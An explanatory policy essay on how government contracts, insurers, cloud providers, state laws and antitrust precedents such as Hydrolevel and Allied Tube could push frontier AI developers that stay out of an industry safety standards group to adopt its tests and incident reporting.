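Companies already ask AI suppliers for security certificates and audit reports. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had also been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate mainly shows that a company has a management system, including assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. It doesn't show that a particular model is safe. The chemical industry's codes had a similar limitation, since they required procedures but didn't require companies to pollute less.

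The US government has more buying power than most companies. Federal policy already directs agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to their own rules where practical. Cloud software, including AI, generally needs a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme before agencies can use it. The government could add a safety test or an incident-reporting rule to its AI contracts without a new statute.

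But agencies also want the most capable models, and only a few companies sell them. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused a term, the government might drop it. The condition would also apply only to what the contract covers, so a developer could report incidents involving the version it sells to agencies and say nothing about failures during its own research, where SAFE has its largest gap.

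### Insurers and cloud providers

Insurers have started to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability insurance. An exclusion leaves the insured company to pay for the harm without requiring it to follow a standard. This may make the company more careful, or it may leave victims with less money to claim.

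Attaching conditions to insurance would work better. An insurer could offer AI cover only to developers that use outside evaluators, or charge less to those that report to SAFE. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has been trying a version of this since 2025, combining a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. It mostly deals with businesses that build or sell agents, whose risks are easier to insure than the catastrophic risks of a frontier developer.

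Insurers have little past data for pricing those risks, and the largest developers, unlike nuclear operators, can operate without much of the insurance. Congress or a state would have to make coverage compulsory before insurers could become real gatekeepers.

Cloud providers could act sooner by adding a testing condition to contracts that already ban illegal and harmful uses of their computers. Each provider would need to accept some lost business, and a developer with several suppliers could move its work to another one. The condition would have little effect on Google, which trains its frontier models on its own computers.

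Amazon and Microsoft have the most influence here, but they have invested in frontier developers, so they might apply a condition to a small customer and find reasons to exempt Anthropic or OpenAI. Such favouritism would be easier to spot if cloud providers published the condition in advance, with the same wording for every customer.

### How far rivals can agree on rules

A condition would be much more effective if all cloud providers imposed it, but antitrust law makes this risky. A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, while an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer can be an illegal boycott. Two Supreme Court cases show how a safety standard can lead to similar antitrust problems.

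The first, in 1982, concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. Hydrolevel, a small company, sold a version with a time delay, in competition with the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped arrange an enquiry about such delays and draft the official reply, which suggested that they were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply against Hydrolevel.

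The court held the society liable even though the society hadn't known what the volunteers were doing and hadn't gained from it. SAFE could face a similar problem if a rival's engineer drafted a SAFE notice calling OpenAI's agent unsafe and the rival's sales team showed it to customers. If the notice was misleading, SAFE could be liable even if its directors had acted honestly. It should therefore keep competitors from judging one another's products.

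In the second case, *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of the National Electrical Code, which many local governments adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote at its 1980 meeting. The proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by four votes. The steel companies argued that they were only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law protects. The court disagreed because the companies had manipulated a private body whose members had an economic interest in the result.

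This protects absent firms, but it also restrains them if they join. OpenAI and Google could send experts to the alliance to argue against SAFE, but they would take a serious legal risk if they packed a meeting with new members just to defeat it. The court accepted that private safety standards can benefit the public when they rest on expert judgement and the process keeps biased companies from controlling the result.

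Under the 2004 statute that spares standards organisations "per se" liability, an organisation that notifies the government in advance owes only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit, instead of the usual triple damages. The protection doesn't extend to the companies taking part or to agreements on prices or market shares. The planned Standards Authority might fail the statute's balance requirement if its three founders control the vote.

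Competitors can publish a test and explain why it is useful, and each can decide alone whether to require it. They can also jointly ask Congress to make it compulsory. They should be much more careful about agreeing to delay their models or to cut off a company that fails the test. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it. That review would be worth the wait for anything close to a coordinated slowdown.

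### Which levers are ready to use

The table ranks the levers by how soon someone could use them against a developer that had stayed out of a standards group.

| Availability | Lever | What it could make a holdout do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | EU AI Act | Meet legal duties, with the code as a benchmark | Few inspectors, and the benchmark isn't a consortium's |
| Now | Purchasing contracts | Follow any standard written into the contract | The developer can refuse to sign |
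| Now | California's SB 53 | Explain its approach to standards and keep its published promises | The company chooses the promises |
| Now, after harm | Negligence lawsuits | Pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented | Slow, and weakest for disasters |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | The same as California, with faster incident reports | New office with untested powers |
| Soon, without a new law | Federal purchasing rules | Pass a test or report incidents to keep government business | The government needs the same few suppliers |
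| Soon, without a new law | Cloud and insurance conditions | Publish tests or accept outside checks | Conflicts of interest and optional insurance |
| After a new law | Compulsory testing, reporting or insurance | Comply whether or not it joins any group | Congress hasn't agreed on a bill |

Some of these could reinforce one another. A large customer might require OpenAI to report to SAFE, and OpenAI might find it simpler to use the same procedure for everyone. If OpenAI then described the procedure in its published framework, California could penalise the company for not following it. OpenAI could avoid that risk by leaving SAFE out of the framework, so the customer would do well to ask for a contract term requiring OpenAI to include it.
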